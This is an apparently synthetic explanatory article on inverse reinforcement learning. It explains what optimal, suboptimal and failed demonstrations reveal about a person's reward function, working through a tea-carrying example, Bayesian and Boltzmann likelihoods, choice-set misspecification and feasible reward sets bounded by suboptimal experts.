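# What optimal, suboptimal and failed demonstrations reveal about a person's reward function

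## Demonstrations, reward functions and the claim at issue

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what an agent (a person, animal or machine) values from a record of what it does. The answer is a reward function, a rule that represents the agent's values by assigning numbers to situations and actions. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018), a survey of the field, traces the idea to work on "inverse optimal control" in the 1960s and notes a closely related idea in economics. The name now common in machine learning comes from a 1998 paper by the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

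In IRL, a learner, usually a computer program, infers a reward function from demonstrations, which are recorded pieces of behaviour. Most methods assume that the demonstrator performs the task well. But people often perform tasks badly or fail at them, and some researchers hold that records of these attempts are also evidence about people's values.

### One household task

Suppose a person is carrying a full mug of tea from the kitchen to a table in the next room, and a rug lies in between. She can walk straight over it in four steps, three of them on the rug, or go round it in seven steps on bare floor.

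At each moment the world is in some state, which includes where she stands, how full the mug is and whether the rug is dry. In each state she can take actions, such as stepping forward or setting the mug down. Researchers usually model such a task as a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and the action, possibly with some chance involved (she may stumble). Her policy is the rule she uses to pick an action in each state. A trajectory is one complete walk, written as a sequence of states and actions.

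Suppose she gains 20 from having tea on the table, loses 1 for each step, and loses a further *c* for each step over the rug with a full mug, because of the risk of stains. The return of a trajectory is its total reward. (Many models also discount later rewards, multiplying the reward at step *t* by γ^*t* for some number γ below 1, but the example doesn't depend on this.) Going round the rug gives a return of 20 − 7 = 13. Going straight over it gives 20 − 4 − 3*c*, or 16 − 3*c*. The way round is therefore better for her if *c* is above 1, and the straight way is better if *c* is below 1.

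Reinforcement learning starts from a known reward function and searches for the policy with the highest expected return. IRL instead infers the reward function from behaviour. In Russell's definition, which Osa and colleagues reproduce, the learner has measurements of an agent's behaviour and sensory inputs, and a model of the physical environment, and must determine the reward function "that the agent is optimizing". Suppose the learner sees the tea carrier go round the rug, already has the other numbers, and assumes that she chose well. It can then conclude that *c* is at least 1 without being told anything about stains.

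A simpler way to use a demonstration is to copy it. Behavioural cloning fits a direct mapping from states to actions, as in ordinary supervised learning, without inferring the purpose of the actions. The two approaches can give different results when circumstances change. If somebody takes up the rug, a copy trained only on walks with the rug in place may well keep making the detour, whereas a learner that has inferred the cost of stepping on the rug can plan a new route. In a real case that the survey describes, engineers used expert demonstrations to recover a cost function for a four-legged robot's footsteps. Because the costs were tied to features of the terrain, the robot could plan its steps on ground that the expert had never shown it. Cloning is still useful for tasks such as tying surgical knots, where a suitable reward function is hard to learn. Osa and some of his colleagues learned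 the movements for that task directly.

### Many reward functions fit the same behaviour

The tea carrier's detour is optimal for every value of *c* from 1 upwards, so we cannot tell from it whether the carrier mildly dislikes stains or is horrified by them. Distinct reward functions can therefore yield the same optimal policy, which is why *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025), like many works before it, calls the IRL problem ill-posed.

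The simplest case is a reward function that is zero everywhere. Under it both routes have a return of zero, and so does pouring the tea on the floor. Anything the person does is optimal, so this reward function fits every possible demonstration. In a task with no end point, so does any reward function that gives every state and action the same number. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, list such constant reward functions among the degenerate solutions that an algorithm may return unless its design prevents this. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that a method guaranteed to recognise an agent with no preferences would have to misjudge some agents that have them, because an indifferent agent may behave exactly like one with preferences.

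Even with the all-zero function excluded, different reward functions can produce the same optimal behaviour. Suppose the tea carrier gets a bonus of 5 on entering the hallway and loses 5 on leaving it. The total reward for each route to the table stays the same, so the ranking of routes does too. This is an example of potential shaping, which assigns any number Φ(*s*) to each state *s* and adds γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*) to the reward for each move from *s* to *s′*. A 1999 proof showed that potential shaping always preserves the set of optimal policies, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends that result.

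More data of the same kind would not help either. *Efficient Reward Identification* considers a learner that knows the demonstrator's exact action probabilities in every state, where the demonstrator seeks reward while keeping its choices as random as it can. Even then, the learner can assign any long-run values to the states, and each assignment has exactly one reward function that reproduces the policy, so many reward functions fit perfectly.

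How much this matters depends on what the learner is for. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a learner that only needs a good policy can use any reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004) may never recover the expert's reward function, yet it produces a policy that does nearly as well as the expert's under that function.

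The ambiguity matters more to anyone who wants to know what a person values, because reward functions that produce the same behaviour in one room can produce different behaviour in another. In the first room, the tea carrier goes round the rug whether *c* is 2 or 5. In a room where the detour takes fifteen steps, its return drops to 5, while the straight route returns 10 if *c* is 2 and only 1 if *c* is 5. She would now cross the rug if *c* is 2 but still go round it if *c* is 5. Watching her in both rooms would narrow *c* down, and the 2022 work on invariance cites research in which combining behaviour from several tasks reduced the ambiguity.

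IRL methods differ largely in how they handle the remaining candidate reward functions. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell preferred the one that most sharply separates the observed policy from other policies. Other methods, described in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), keep a probability distribution over reward functions and update it as more behaviour is observed. A demonstration is then useful if it makes some candidates more probable than others, even if it doesn't single one out.

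### Optimal, suboptimal and failed demonstrations

An optimal demonstration is behaviour with the highest expected return under the demonstrator's reward function. A suboptimal demonstration has a lower expected return under that function than an optimal one. A failed demonstration is an attempt that did not reach the demonstrator's goal.

These categories overlap because optimality depends on expected return, while failure depends on what actually happened. Someone who carefully takes the best route but slips on a wet tile has failed without making a poor choice. If she instead strolls through the garden before delivering the tea, she has succeeded, but suboptimally unless she likes the garden.

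The remark about the garden is more than a quibble. All three definitions refer to the demonstrator's own reward function or goal, and that is what the learner is trying to find out. Kim and colleagues make the dependence explicit in their measure of suboptimality:

SubOpt(*r*, *d*) = max over *d̃* of (*r*·*d̃*) − *r*·*d*

Here *d* records how often the demonstrator takes each action in each state, *r* is a reward function, *r*·*d* is the return that *r* gives to this behaviour, and *d̃* ranges over all the behaviour that the environment permits. The shortfall can be calculated only for a given *r*. For the seven-step walk round the rug, a reward function with *c* = 0 gives a shortfall of 16 − 13 = 3, so the walk is suboptimal. With *c* = 2, the straight way is worth only 10, so the shortfall is zero and the walk is optimal. Whether the same walk is optimal therefore depends on *r*, which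 is what the learner is trying to infer.

An observer has to know a person's goal to tell whether they failed, even though failure can look more objective because anyone can see a broken mug. If the observer sees tea go down the sink, the person may have failed to deliver it or succeeded in disposing of it.

So a learner cannot sort demonstrations by quality and then learn the reward function from the good ones unless it has information beyond the recordings. A person might judge each attempt, or the learner might rely on a demonstrator model, which is an assumption about how a reward function produces behaviour, including errors.

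Early IRL used the simplest demonstrator model, which allows for no errors. Ng and Russell defined the task as extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior". Later work softened this assumption but did not abandon it. Osa and colleagues describe demonstrations as "(approximately) optimal". *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) still generally assumes that demonstrations are optimal under the person's "internal" reward function, and according to Kim and colleagues, so does the typical IRL method in 2026.

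The assumption removes the circularity, but it makes the learner treat every mistake as a preference. The 2018 survey gives an example from route planning over rough ground. A learner that treats the expert as optimal marks the ground under the expert's path as easy to cross. If the path was a poor one, the learner has marked the wrong ground. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, called this a critical flaw. A person guiding a robot's arm through a household chore for the first time may know exactly what she wants and execute it badly. A method that searches for a reward function under which her movements look near-optimal will miss what she intended, and a robot trained on the result will be about as clumsy as she was.

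In a 2018 survey, Osa and colleagues write that the usual aim is to learn from successful trajectories, but that failed demonstrations "also contain information that can be used for learning". Their example is a method that steers the learner away from the features of attempts already marked as failures.

### Three versions of the claim

That sentence makes a modest claim, which is easy to mistake for a much stronger one. The idea that every demonstration is informative can mean at least three different things, and evidence for one may not support the others.

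The most cautious version of the claim is that any demonstration can shift belief about the reward function, provided that the demonstrator model is right. The shift depends on how probable the behaviour would be under each candidate reward function. The usual demonstrator model makes better options more probable without ruling out mistakes, so even a bad choice is more likely under some reward functions than under others. An exception is a person who moves entirely at random. Any given walk would be equally probable whatever she valued, so watching her would not change belief. The proviso matters more than this exception, because a learner with the wrong demonstrator model will also shift its belief, perhaps in the wrong direction.

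A stronger version of the claim is that demonstrations of every quality are equally useful. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) reports relevant experiments, in which a learner asked people to compare pairs of behaviours in three simulated tasks, starting with or without a demonstration. After one demonstration and 10 comparisons, the learner was as close to the true reward function as it was without a demonstration after 30 comparisons in a driving task, 35 in a spacecraft-landing task and 20 in a reaching task for a robot arm. Good demonstrations were much harder to give for the robot arm, and adding more of these lower-quality demonstrations concentrated the learner's initial belief further from the true reward function, which could slow learning.

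This is evidence against treating poor demonstrations as if they were good ones. It is weaker evidence that poor demonstrations reveal little, because a demonstrator model that accounted for such errors might have led to different conclusions from the same recordings. Some poor demonstrations may even reveal more than good ones. If the tea carrier steps onto the rug, stops, backs off and takes the long way, she has wasted steps whatever the value of *c*. Yet her change of mind is arguably better evidence that she cares about the rug than a smooth detour, which might be habit.

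The third version, which matters most in practice, is that the learner need not know how good a demonstration was. Most of the successes with imperfect demonstrations do not test this, because the learner was given that information. The method of Kim and colleagues requires a declared upper limit on how much return each demonstrator's behaviour loses, and its guarantees hold only if these limits are loose enough not to exclude the true reward function. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) uses failures as well as successes, but a teacher labels them. Its experiments used synthetic demonstrations ranked by the true reward function. The 2019 locomotion experiments of Brown and colleagues also ranked demonstrations by their true returns, although the method tolerated a good deal of noise in the rankings. In both cases the experimenters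 could rank demonstrations this way because they had written the reward function themselves, which nobody can do for a person's values.

Without such labels, the learner must judge quality some other way. Brown and colleagues mention methods that cope with a few unlabelled bad demonstrations, but only when most of the others come from experts. Other researchers estimate each demonstrator's expertise from their behaviour. Kim and colleagues object that fitting a reward function to the data in this way tends to give high reward to whatever demonstrators do often, whether or not they would do it at their best.

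The same difficulty comes up in writing on AI alignment, where the hope is sometimes that a machine can learn human values well enough to serve them better than people do. In the discussion under the essay *What is ambitious value learning?*, its author argues that this requires a good model of the mistakes people make. One reader made a proposal that the author took to assume that people may be wrong in anything they do except when they talk about how they want their lives to go. The author thought this was better than most such assumptions, but the reader replied that he was almost certainly mistaken about how he wanted his own life to go.

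## How a choice becomes evidence about reward

A learner that allows for mistakes has to decide how much each piece of behaviour should change its beliefs. It usually does this with Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief given new evidence. Ramachandran and Amir applied the rule to reward functions in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007).

The learner begins with a prior probability P(*R*) for each candidate reward function *R*. A demonstrator model supplies the likelihood P(*d* | *R*), the probability that a person with reward function *R* would behave in way *d*. After the learner has seen *d*, Bayes' rule gives each candidate a posterior probability:

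P(*R* | *d*) = P(*d* | *R*) × P(*R*) / P(*d*)

The term P(*d*) is the same for every candidate, so it cancels when we compare two of them:

P(R1 | *d*) / P(R2 | *d*) = [P(*d* | R1) / P(*d* | R2)] × [P(R1) / P(R2)]

The first bracket on the right is the likelihood ratio, which contains all the evidence that *d* provides about R1 against R2. If people with R1 are three times as likely to behave this way as people with R2, the odds on R1 triple. If both are equally likely to do it, the odds don't change. The formula doesn't measure how good the behaviour was, so a clumsy act can change the odds more than a flawless one.

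### The Boltzmann formula

To use Bayes' rule, the learner needs numbers for the likelihoods. Ramachandran and Amir assumed that an expert tries to maximise her return but may slip, and that she is more likely to take an action the more return it makes possible. For a person who picks one option *c* from a set *C*, the usual version of this assumption is the Boltzmann formula:

P(*c* | *R*) = exp(β*R*(*c*)) / Σ exp(β*R*(*c′*)), where the sum runs over every option *c′* in *C*

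The rationality coefficient β sets how reliably she picks better options. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she becomes almost certain to choose the best option. The logarithm of the odds that she picks *c* rather than *c′* is β × (*R*(*c*) − *R*(*c′*)), so her choice probabilities depend only on differences in value and stay the same if 10 is added to the value of every option.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) justifies the formula with Herbert Simon's idea that people settle for options that are good enough. If we know only how far a person's choices fall short of the best option on average, many probability distributions fit that average. The Boltzmann distribution has the highest entropy of these, so it adds the fewest further assumptions. A larger average shortfall corresponds to a smaller β.

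This is a reason for an ignorant learner to adopt the formula, but it isn't evidence that people choose this way. There is better evidence for the weaker claim that people choose the better option more often when the gap in value is larger. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) write in *Time Will Tell* that perhaps one of the most robust facts in psychology is that people judge correctly more often as the difference between two stimuli grows. They cite a 1951 study that found the same pattern in gambling decisions as the gap in estimated value grew. The Boltzmann formula has this property, but so do many other formulas.

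Ramachandran and Amir tested their method on simulated agents that were good but not perfect. One had stopped learning before it reached the optimal policy, and another planned only a limited number of steps ahead. Their method recovered reward functions closer to the true ones than Ng and Russell's 2000 algorithm did. Ramachandran and Amir also proved that the older algorithm is a special case of their own. The older algorithm returns the most probable reward function when the learner knows the expert's whole policy, that policy is optimal, and the prior favours rewards near zero.

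### Three options and three reward functions

Suppose a person picks one of three options, A, B or C, and the learner is considering three reward functions. With β = 1, the person picks an option worth 2 with probability e² / (e² + e + 1), or 0.665. The table gives the value of each option, with its probability in brackets.

| Option | R1 | R2 | R3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 (0.665) | 2 (0.665) | 0 (0.090) |
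| B | 1 (0.245) | 0 (0.090) | 1 (0.245) |
| C | 0 (0.090) | 1 (0.245) | 2 (0.665) |

If she chooses A, the learner cannot tell R1 from R2. A is the best option under both and equally probable under both, so the likelihood ratio is 1. If she chooses B, she has made a mistake under either reward function, but that mistake is more probable under R1 (0.245) than under R2 (0.090). The likelihood ratio is about 2.7, which raises the probability of R1 from 0.5 to 0.73.

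Whether A or B is the more informative choice depends on which reward functions are being compared. R1 and R3 rank the options in opposite orders, but choosing B doesn't help distinguish them because B is in the middle of both rankings. Choosing A does, because A is 7.4 times as likely under R1 as under R3. If a learner starts with all three reward functions equally probable, its probabilities for R1, R2 and R3 become 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06 after seeing A, and 0.42, 0.16 and 0.42 after seeing B.

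When a person chooses repeatedly, the learner multiplies the ratios from each choice. Three choices of B raise the odds on R1 against R2 to about 20 to 1. This assumes that the choices are independent given the reward function. If she misread the menu once and picked B three times as a result, the learner has counted one mistake three times. Biased choosers regularly violate the assumption because their errors follow a pattern.

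We can also calculate how much information, in bits, the learner should expect to gain from a choice before seeing it. A learner with even odds between R1 and R2 has one bit of uncertainty. With β = 1, the person chooses A about two thirds of the time, and the learner gains nothing. She chooses B or C the other third of the time, and either choice cuts the uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.84. The average gain is therefore 0.335 × 0.16, or 0.054 bits per choice.

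| β | Probability of choosing A | Probability of R1 after seeing B | Average information, R1 against R2 (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.73 | 0.054 |
| 1.6 | 0.805 | 0.83 | 0.068 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.99 | 0.006 |

As β rises, the person makes fewer mistakes, but each mistake becomes stronger evidence. The average evidence per choice peaks near β = 1.6, then falls towards zero because a perfect chooser picks A every time under both reward functions.

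Mistakes help here only because R1 and R2 agree on the best option. R1 and R3 disagree about it, so for that pair the average rises from 0.36 bits at β = 1 to one bit in the limit of perfect choice. Another way to distinguish R1 from R2 is to remove A from the options. A perfect chooser would then pick B under R1 and C under R2, so one choice would be enough to tell them apart.

### What errors reveal about strength of preference

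If β is infinite, a person always picks a best option, so her choice shows only that the chosen option is at least as good as each alternative. A learner who watches her choose from enough menus can work out her whole ranking, but not how strongly she prefers one option to another. If she prefers tea to coffee, she will pick tea every time, whether the preference is slight or enormous.

A Boltzmann-rational person's choices also reveal how much more she values one option than another. If she picks tea 73% of the time, the difference in value is 1/β, and if she picks it 95% of the time, about 3/β. Economists have developed the same idea. In *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (2020), differences in utility represent both how strong a preference is and how easy two options are to compare, and an analyst can recover those differences, as well as the order of the options, from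 random choice.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, used an extreme example to prove that an irrational person's choices can reveal more about reward than a perfect chooser's. In the example, one action is worth some whole number θ between 1 and a maximum, and the other is worth 0. A perfect chooser always takes the first action, whatever θ is, so her policy contains no information about θ. A Boltzmann-rational chooser takes it with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−βθ)), which is different for every θ, so her policy identifies θ exactly.

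The result concerns her exact choice probabilities, which a learner could know only after watching her indefinitely. With β = 1, she takes the worse action about once in 149 choices if θ is 5 and once in 404 if θ is 6, so telling these apart would take a very long record. Even so, Chan and colleagues found that a learner inferred the reward better from 30 steps of Boltzmann-rational behaviour with β = 10 than from 30 steps of perfect behaviour. They used small random decision problems with 64 candidate reward functions, and the learner's model of the simulated person was exactly right in both cases.

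The tea carrier example from the previous section shows why rare errors can be so informative. Her detour could not reveal whether the penalty for each step on the rug was 2 or 5. Suppose that β = 1 and that the two routes, with the same returns as before, are her only options. She takes the detour with probability 0.953 if the penalty is 2 and almost 1 if it is 5, so seeing it barely changes the odds. But she walks straight across with probability 0.047 if the penalty is 2, and only about 0.000006 if it is 5. A single crossing therefore gives a likelihood ratio of more than 7,000 to 1 in favour of the lower penalty.

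We should be suspicious of a ratio that large because it depends on the formula being right about events that almost never happen. Someone who hates stains may still cross the rug because the phone is ringing. If distraction alone sends her across once in a thousand walks, however much she hates stains, the ratio falls to about 48 to 1. That is still strong evidence, but it is more than a hundred times weaker than before.

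Alós-Ferrer and colleagues take this objection much further, pointing out that an observer can learn nothing about preferences from noisy choices without assuming something about the noise. For example, suppose that option *x* feels better to someone than *y* by 1 on four occasions out of five, and *y* feels better by 5 on the fifth. She picks *x* 80% of the time, yet *y* is worth more to her on average. A learner that uses the Boltzmann formula would wrongly infer that she prefers *x*. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) extends the problem to people who also put a value on the options. If the only assumption is that the noise in choices and in valuations averages zero, any pattern of choices and valuations is possible.

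As a remedy, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues propose recording how long each decision takes. People decide faster when the difference in value is large, so in the example the occasional choices of *y* should be quick. If they are fairly slow instead, large hidden differences in favour of *y* cannot be causing them. Suppose *p* is the share of choices that go to *x*. An observer can conclude that *x* is worth at least as much as *y* if, at every time *t*, the fraction of *y* choices made by then is no more than *p*/(1 − *p*) times the fraction of *x* choices made by then. This method assumes that easier decisions are faster, but it doesn't assume any particular shape for the noise in value.

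Even if the Boltzmann formula is right, the learner must know β to infer how strong a person's preferences are from how often they err, because a careless person with strong preferences can make the same choices as a careful person with weak ones.

### Many kinds of behaviour as choices

Jeon and colleagues argue that a demonstration is implicitly a choice from a set of options, as are many other things people do around robots. They call this idea reward-rational choice. To interpret a person's behaviour, the learner specifies the options the person could have picked and a "grounding function" that maps each option to something the robot could do. The learner then applies the Boltzmann formula to the returns of those robot behaviours.

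For a demonstration, the options are all the trajectories the person could have performed, and they need no translation. For an off switch, the options are to press it, which translates into the robot staying where it is for the rest of the time, or to leave it alone, which translates into the robot carrying on. Pressing the switch is therefore evidence that staying still is better than what the robot was about to do. The method can also apply to the state of a room after people have left it. If a carpet lies on the quickest way through and nobody has walked on it, people have probably chosen to go round it.

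How a robot interprets a person's rewards and punishments can matter a good deal. Experiments cited by Jeon and colleagues found that people reward and punish relative to what they expected. Jeon and colleagues therefore treat punishment as a choice of the expected behaviour over the actual behaviour, rather than as a number for the robot to maximise.

Since every kind of behaviour now has a likelihood, the learner can multiply the likelihoods. It can also request the kind of feedback expected to be most informative. In simulated grid worlds, Jeon and colleagues found that demonstrations were the best feedback to request at the start, when the learner had little information, and that comparisons between two trajectories became better later. The simulation assumed error-free feedback, so it does not show whether the same order would suit real people.

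Brown and colleagues, in their 2025 work on mixed demonstrations, object that the set of all possible trajectories is often too large to compute with, and that a single choice of the best option cannot express a ranking or a dislike. Both objections are to treating all feedback as a choice of one best option, which the Bayesian argument doesn't require. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) uses the Boltzmann formula for demonstrations but a different likelihood for emergency stops, in which the chance that a supervisor intervenes rises as the robot's errors accumulate. It combines the two by Bayes' rule.

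### The alternatives that the learner assumes

The learner sees what the person did but usually has to guess what else she could have done. The guess affects the denominator of the Boltzmann formula and can change the conclusion. Suppose C was sold out in the three-option example, and the learner knows it. Choosing A, which did not distinguish R1 from R2 before, now slightly favours R2 (its probability is 0.88 under R2 and 0.73 under R1), because B, the only alternative, is worse under R2 than under R1. Choosing B, which did not distinguish R1 from R3 before, now favours R3 by a factor of 2.7. A learner that wrongly believed C was on sale would miss both differences.

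*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping makes it the only one she notices. A cheaper packet with more peanuts is on the same shelf. A robot that assumes she considered both will conclude that she likes flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

One study used simulated grid worlds containing lava to measure the loss when a robot is wrong about which routes a person could have chosen. The simulated person took the best route from her own set, while the robot assumed a different set. The median loss was zero in every class of error tested, because the robot's beliefs usually didn't shift enough to change its plan. The worst class had a much higher mean loss than the others. In that class, each set contained routes that the other lacked, and the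 best route was only in the robot's set. One simulated person had two bad routes available and took the one with slightly less lava. Every other route in the robot's set was shorter or crossed less lava, so the robot inferred the opposite of the truth, that she wanted a long walk through lava.

The mean loss in this class was 2.06, compared with 0.23 when the robot's set contained all the person's routes plus a better one. A few extreme cases drove the higher figure, and the experimenters had drawn the sets at random, so we can't infer from these numbers how often such errors occur in practice. Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err towards assuming too many options. This should avoid the worst reversals, but it would not have helped with the peanuts, where the robot's mistake was to assume an option the shopper hadn't considered.

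Two learners can agree on which routes are available and still disagree about how the person chooses among them. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) describes three equally good routes between two places. If the driver chooses among whole routes, each has a probability of one third. If she chooses at each junction, and two of the routes share their first turn, those two have a probability of one quarter each and the third has one half. Her values are the same in both models, but learners using different models would infer different things about those values from seeing her take the third route.

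Ziebart and colleagues compared the two models on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. On trips held back for testing, the most likely path in the whole-route model matched 78.8% of the distance driven, against 77.3% for the junction model. The whole-route model also gave the actual routes on those trips a higher probability. To make the calculation faster, they restricted the whole-route model to a smaller class of reasonably good routes, so they too had to decide which alternatives to count.

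### When a demonstration carries no information

A demonstration *d* carries no information about the reward function exactly when P(*d* | *R*) is the same for every candidate *R* that the prior has not ruled out. The posterior then equals the prior. For a Boltzmann-rational chooser who picks *c*, the sum of exp(β(*R*(*c′*) − *R*(*c*))) over all options *c′* must be the same under every such candidate. Choosing B meets this condition for R1 and R3, since the sum is e + 1 + 1/e under both.

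That condition applies to one observed choice. Had the same person picked A, the learner could have separated R1 from R3 quite well. For a choice to be uninformative whatever she picks, every option must have the same probability under every candidate. With a known β, this happens in only two situations:

- β is zero, so that she chooses at random whatever she values.
- The candidates differ only by a constant across the available options. If R1 gives every option exactly 5 more than R2 does, no choice from that set can separate them. A set with a single option is the simplest case.

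In an example from Jeon and colleagues, a person compares two paths to a goal, one across a rug and one around it. Reaching the goal adds the same constant to the reward of both paths, so it cancels out of the formula, and the comparison is evidence about the rug but not the goal. A full demonstration can also be evidence about the goal, because the person could have wandered off and never reached it.

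A perfect chooser's choices are uninformative more often, because they can't distinguish between candidate reward functions that agree on which options are best, as long as the person breaks ties the same way under each.

In tasks with many steps, reward functions can differ in more complicated ways and still predict the same behaviour. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that two reward functions produce the same Boltzmann-rational policy if and only if they differ by potential shaping and redistribution. Redistribution moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the action's expected reward the same. For example, a learner could assign a lower reward to stumbling on a wet tile and a higher reward to crossing it safely, by amounts that balance on average.

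Luck cancels out of the likelihood ratio for a similar reason. The probability of a trajectory is the probability of the person's actions multiplied by the probability of the outcomes that followed from them. If the learner knows how likely each outcome is given the action, the second factor is the same under every candidate reward function, so it cancels. The tea carrier's decision to step on the tile may be evidence about what she values, but the fact that she then slipped adds no further evidence.

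## How suboptimal demonstrators narrow the set of possible rewards

The Boltzmann formula assigns a probability to every mistake, and for rare mistakes that probability may be far off. A more cautious learner assumes only that the demonstrator's return fell short of the best possible return by no more than a stated amount. It rules out every reward function under which the shortfall would be larger. The remaining functions make up the feasible reward set, and the learner treats none of them as more probable than another.

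### What one optimal expert leaves open

For an optimal expert the stated amount is zero, so the feasible reward set contains every reward function under which she could not have done better. In the tea carrier's case, this meant every penalty *c* of 1 or more. Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, start from an exact description of the set that earlier research had worked out. A reward function *r* belongs to it if and only if some V and ζ satisfy

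*r*(*s*, *a*) = V(*s*) − γE[V(*s′*)] − ζ(*s*, *a*)

Here V can assign any number to each state, and E[V(*s′*)] is its average over the possible next states. The two terms containing V are a form of potential shaping, which never changes the best policy. The last term, ζ(*s*, *a*), is zero for actions that the expert takes and zero or more for the others. It is the return she would lose by taking action *a* once and then going back to her usual policy.

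Watching an optimal demonstrator shows a learner where ζ must be zero, but not how large it is elsewhere. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, the only upper limit on ζ is the largest possible return, 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. Watching a suboptimal demonstrator as well can reduce that upper limit.

### Adding a weaker expert

Poiani and colleagues consider a racing company that can observe test drivers and young drivers as well as professionals. The goal is to infer the professionals' reward function. For each weaker driver, the learner also has a suboptimality bound ξ, an upper limit on how much return the driver loses under that reward function.

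Their simplest example has one decision, between actions A1 and A2, after which everyone behaves the same way. The optimal expert takes A1, so *r*(A1) ≥ *r*(A2). A second expert takes A2 and loses at most ξ, so *r*(A1) − *r*(A2) ≤ ξ. If both rewards lie between 0 and 1, every possible pair is a point in a unit square. The optimal expert's choice rules out the half of the square where *r*(A2) > *r*(A1), leaving a triangle. The limit on the second expert's loss narrows this triangle to a strip along the diagonal, with an area of ½ − (1 − ξ)²/2. For ξ = 0.5 the strip covers 0.375 of the square, and for ξ = 0.2 it covers 0.18. These areas aren't probabilities, because the method doesn't rank the points in the strip by likelihood.

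The same reasoning applies to the tea carrier, whose detour returns 13 and whose straight route returns 16 − 3*c*. Suppose a second person walks straight across, and the learner knows that, under the first carrier's reward function, this route returns at most 2 less than the detour. Then 3*c* − 3 is at most 2, so *c* must lie between 1 and about 1.67.

Most of this information comes from the bound, not from watching the second person. If nobody had crossed the rug, but a reliable friend had said that the first carrier would lose at most 2 in reward by crossing, the learner would have reached the same conclusion. The demonstration only shows which behaviour the bound applies to. The second person's values don't matter, since the bound refers to the first carrier's.

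The second expert adds no information if she behaves exactly like the first, or if ξ is at least 1/(1 − γ), since nobody can lose more than that. Otherwise, her total loss is the discounted sum, over all her departures from the optimal policy, of the loss ζ from each departure times how often she makes it. Since this total is at most ξ, the loss from any one action is at most ξ divided by how often she takes it. If she takes A2 only one time in ten and the learner's bound is still 0.2, the limit on *r*(A1) − *r*(A2) is 2, which rules out nothing when rewards lie between 0 and 1. The most useful second expert therefore behaves very differently from the first and still does nearly as well.

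A learner has no obvious source for ξ. The published version, *Sub-optimal Experts mitigate Ambiguity in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives bounds for experts who are suboptimal for a known reason. If the second expert wants the same things but discounts the future by γ′ instead of γ, she loses at most 2|γ − γ′| / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ′)). This bound is useful only when the two discount factors are close. For 0.9 and 0.8 it is 10, which is already the largest possible loss, while for 0.9 and 0.89 it is about 1.8. A similar bound covers an expert who plans with a mistaken idea of how the environment works, and it is also useful only when the mistake is small.

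In a numerical check on a small forest-management problem, Poiani and colleagues calculated the bounds from the true reward function. A racing company can't do that because it doesn't know its professional drivers' reward function. It knows how much slower its young drivers are, but lap times measure lost return only if the professionals care about nothing but speed.

A smaller feasible set is also no easier to estimate. Poiani and colleagues suppose that the learner can pick any state and action, see what happens next, and see what each expert would do in that state. To get within ε of the true set with probability 1 − δ, in a task with *S* states and *A* actions, the number of samples it needs can be of the order of

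*SA*(*S* + log(1/δ)) / (ε²(1 − γ)²)

The learner would need this many samples for the optimal expert alone, so the weaker experts never reduce the number. They can increase it if they take some actions only rarely, because the learner has to estimate how often they take them. If π is the smallest nonzero probability with which a weaker expert takes an action, and the largest ξ is below π, the learner may also need about (ξ/π)² × *S* log(1/δ) / (ε²π) samples. With two actions and γ = 0.9, and ignoring constant factors, this second number can exceed the first only if π is below 1 in 200. An algorithm that samples every state and action equally often matches the best possible algorithm, up to logarithmic factors, as long as no bound exceeds π.

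### Doing without an optimal expert

Poiani and colleagues always assume that one of the people watched is optimal and that the learner knows which one. Kim and colleagues drop this assumption. They have only imperfect demonstrators, each with her own bound, and they keep a reward function *r* if

SubOpt(*r*, *d*) ≤ ξ

for every demonstrator, where *d* is her behaviour and SubOpt is the shortfall defined earlier. The feasible set is the overlap of the sets that the individual demonstrators allow, so an extra demonstrator can shrink it but never enlarge it. Each bound amounts to a collection of linear inequalities in *r*, so a computer can search the set by linear programming, a standard method for optimising under such constraints.

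Kim and colleagues require rewards to be non-negative and to sum to 1 across all state-action pairs, which gives the bounds a fixed scale. They describe behaviour by the share of discounted time spent on each pair. The loss then always lies between 0 and 1.

A new demonstrator narrows the feasible set exactly when at least one reward function still in it would make her loss greater than her bound. Kim and colleagues also give a test that is easier to apply but misses some cases. Suppose the earlier demonstrators visited 50 pairs between them, and the newcomer spends half her time on other pairs. Every earlier demonstrator is optimal under the reward function that divides a total reward of 1 equally among those 50 pairs, so that function is still in the set. Under it, the newcomer loses half of 1/50, or 0.01, so it drops out if her bound is below 0.01. The threshold is low because the reward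 is spread over so many pairs.

The set of possible reward functions may stop shrinking while bad candidates remain in it, so Kim and colleagues ask how far the truly optimal behaviour could fall short of the best achievable reward under any function left in the set. If the largest shortfall is zero, that behaviour is optimal under every remaining function.

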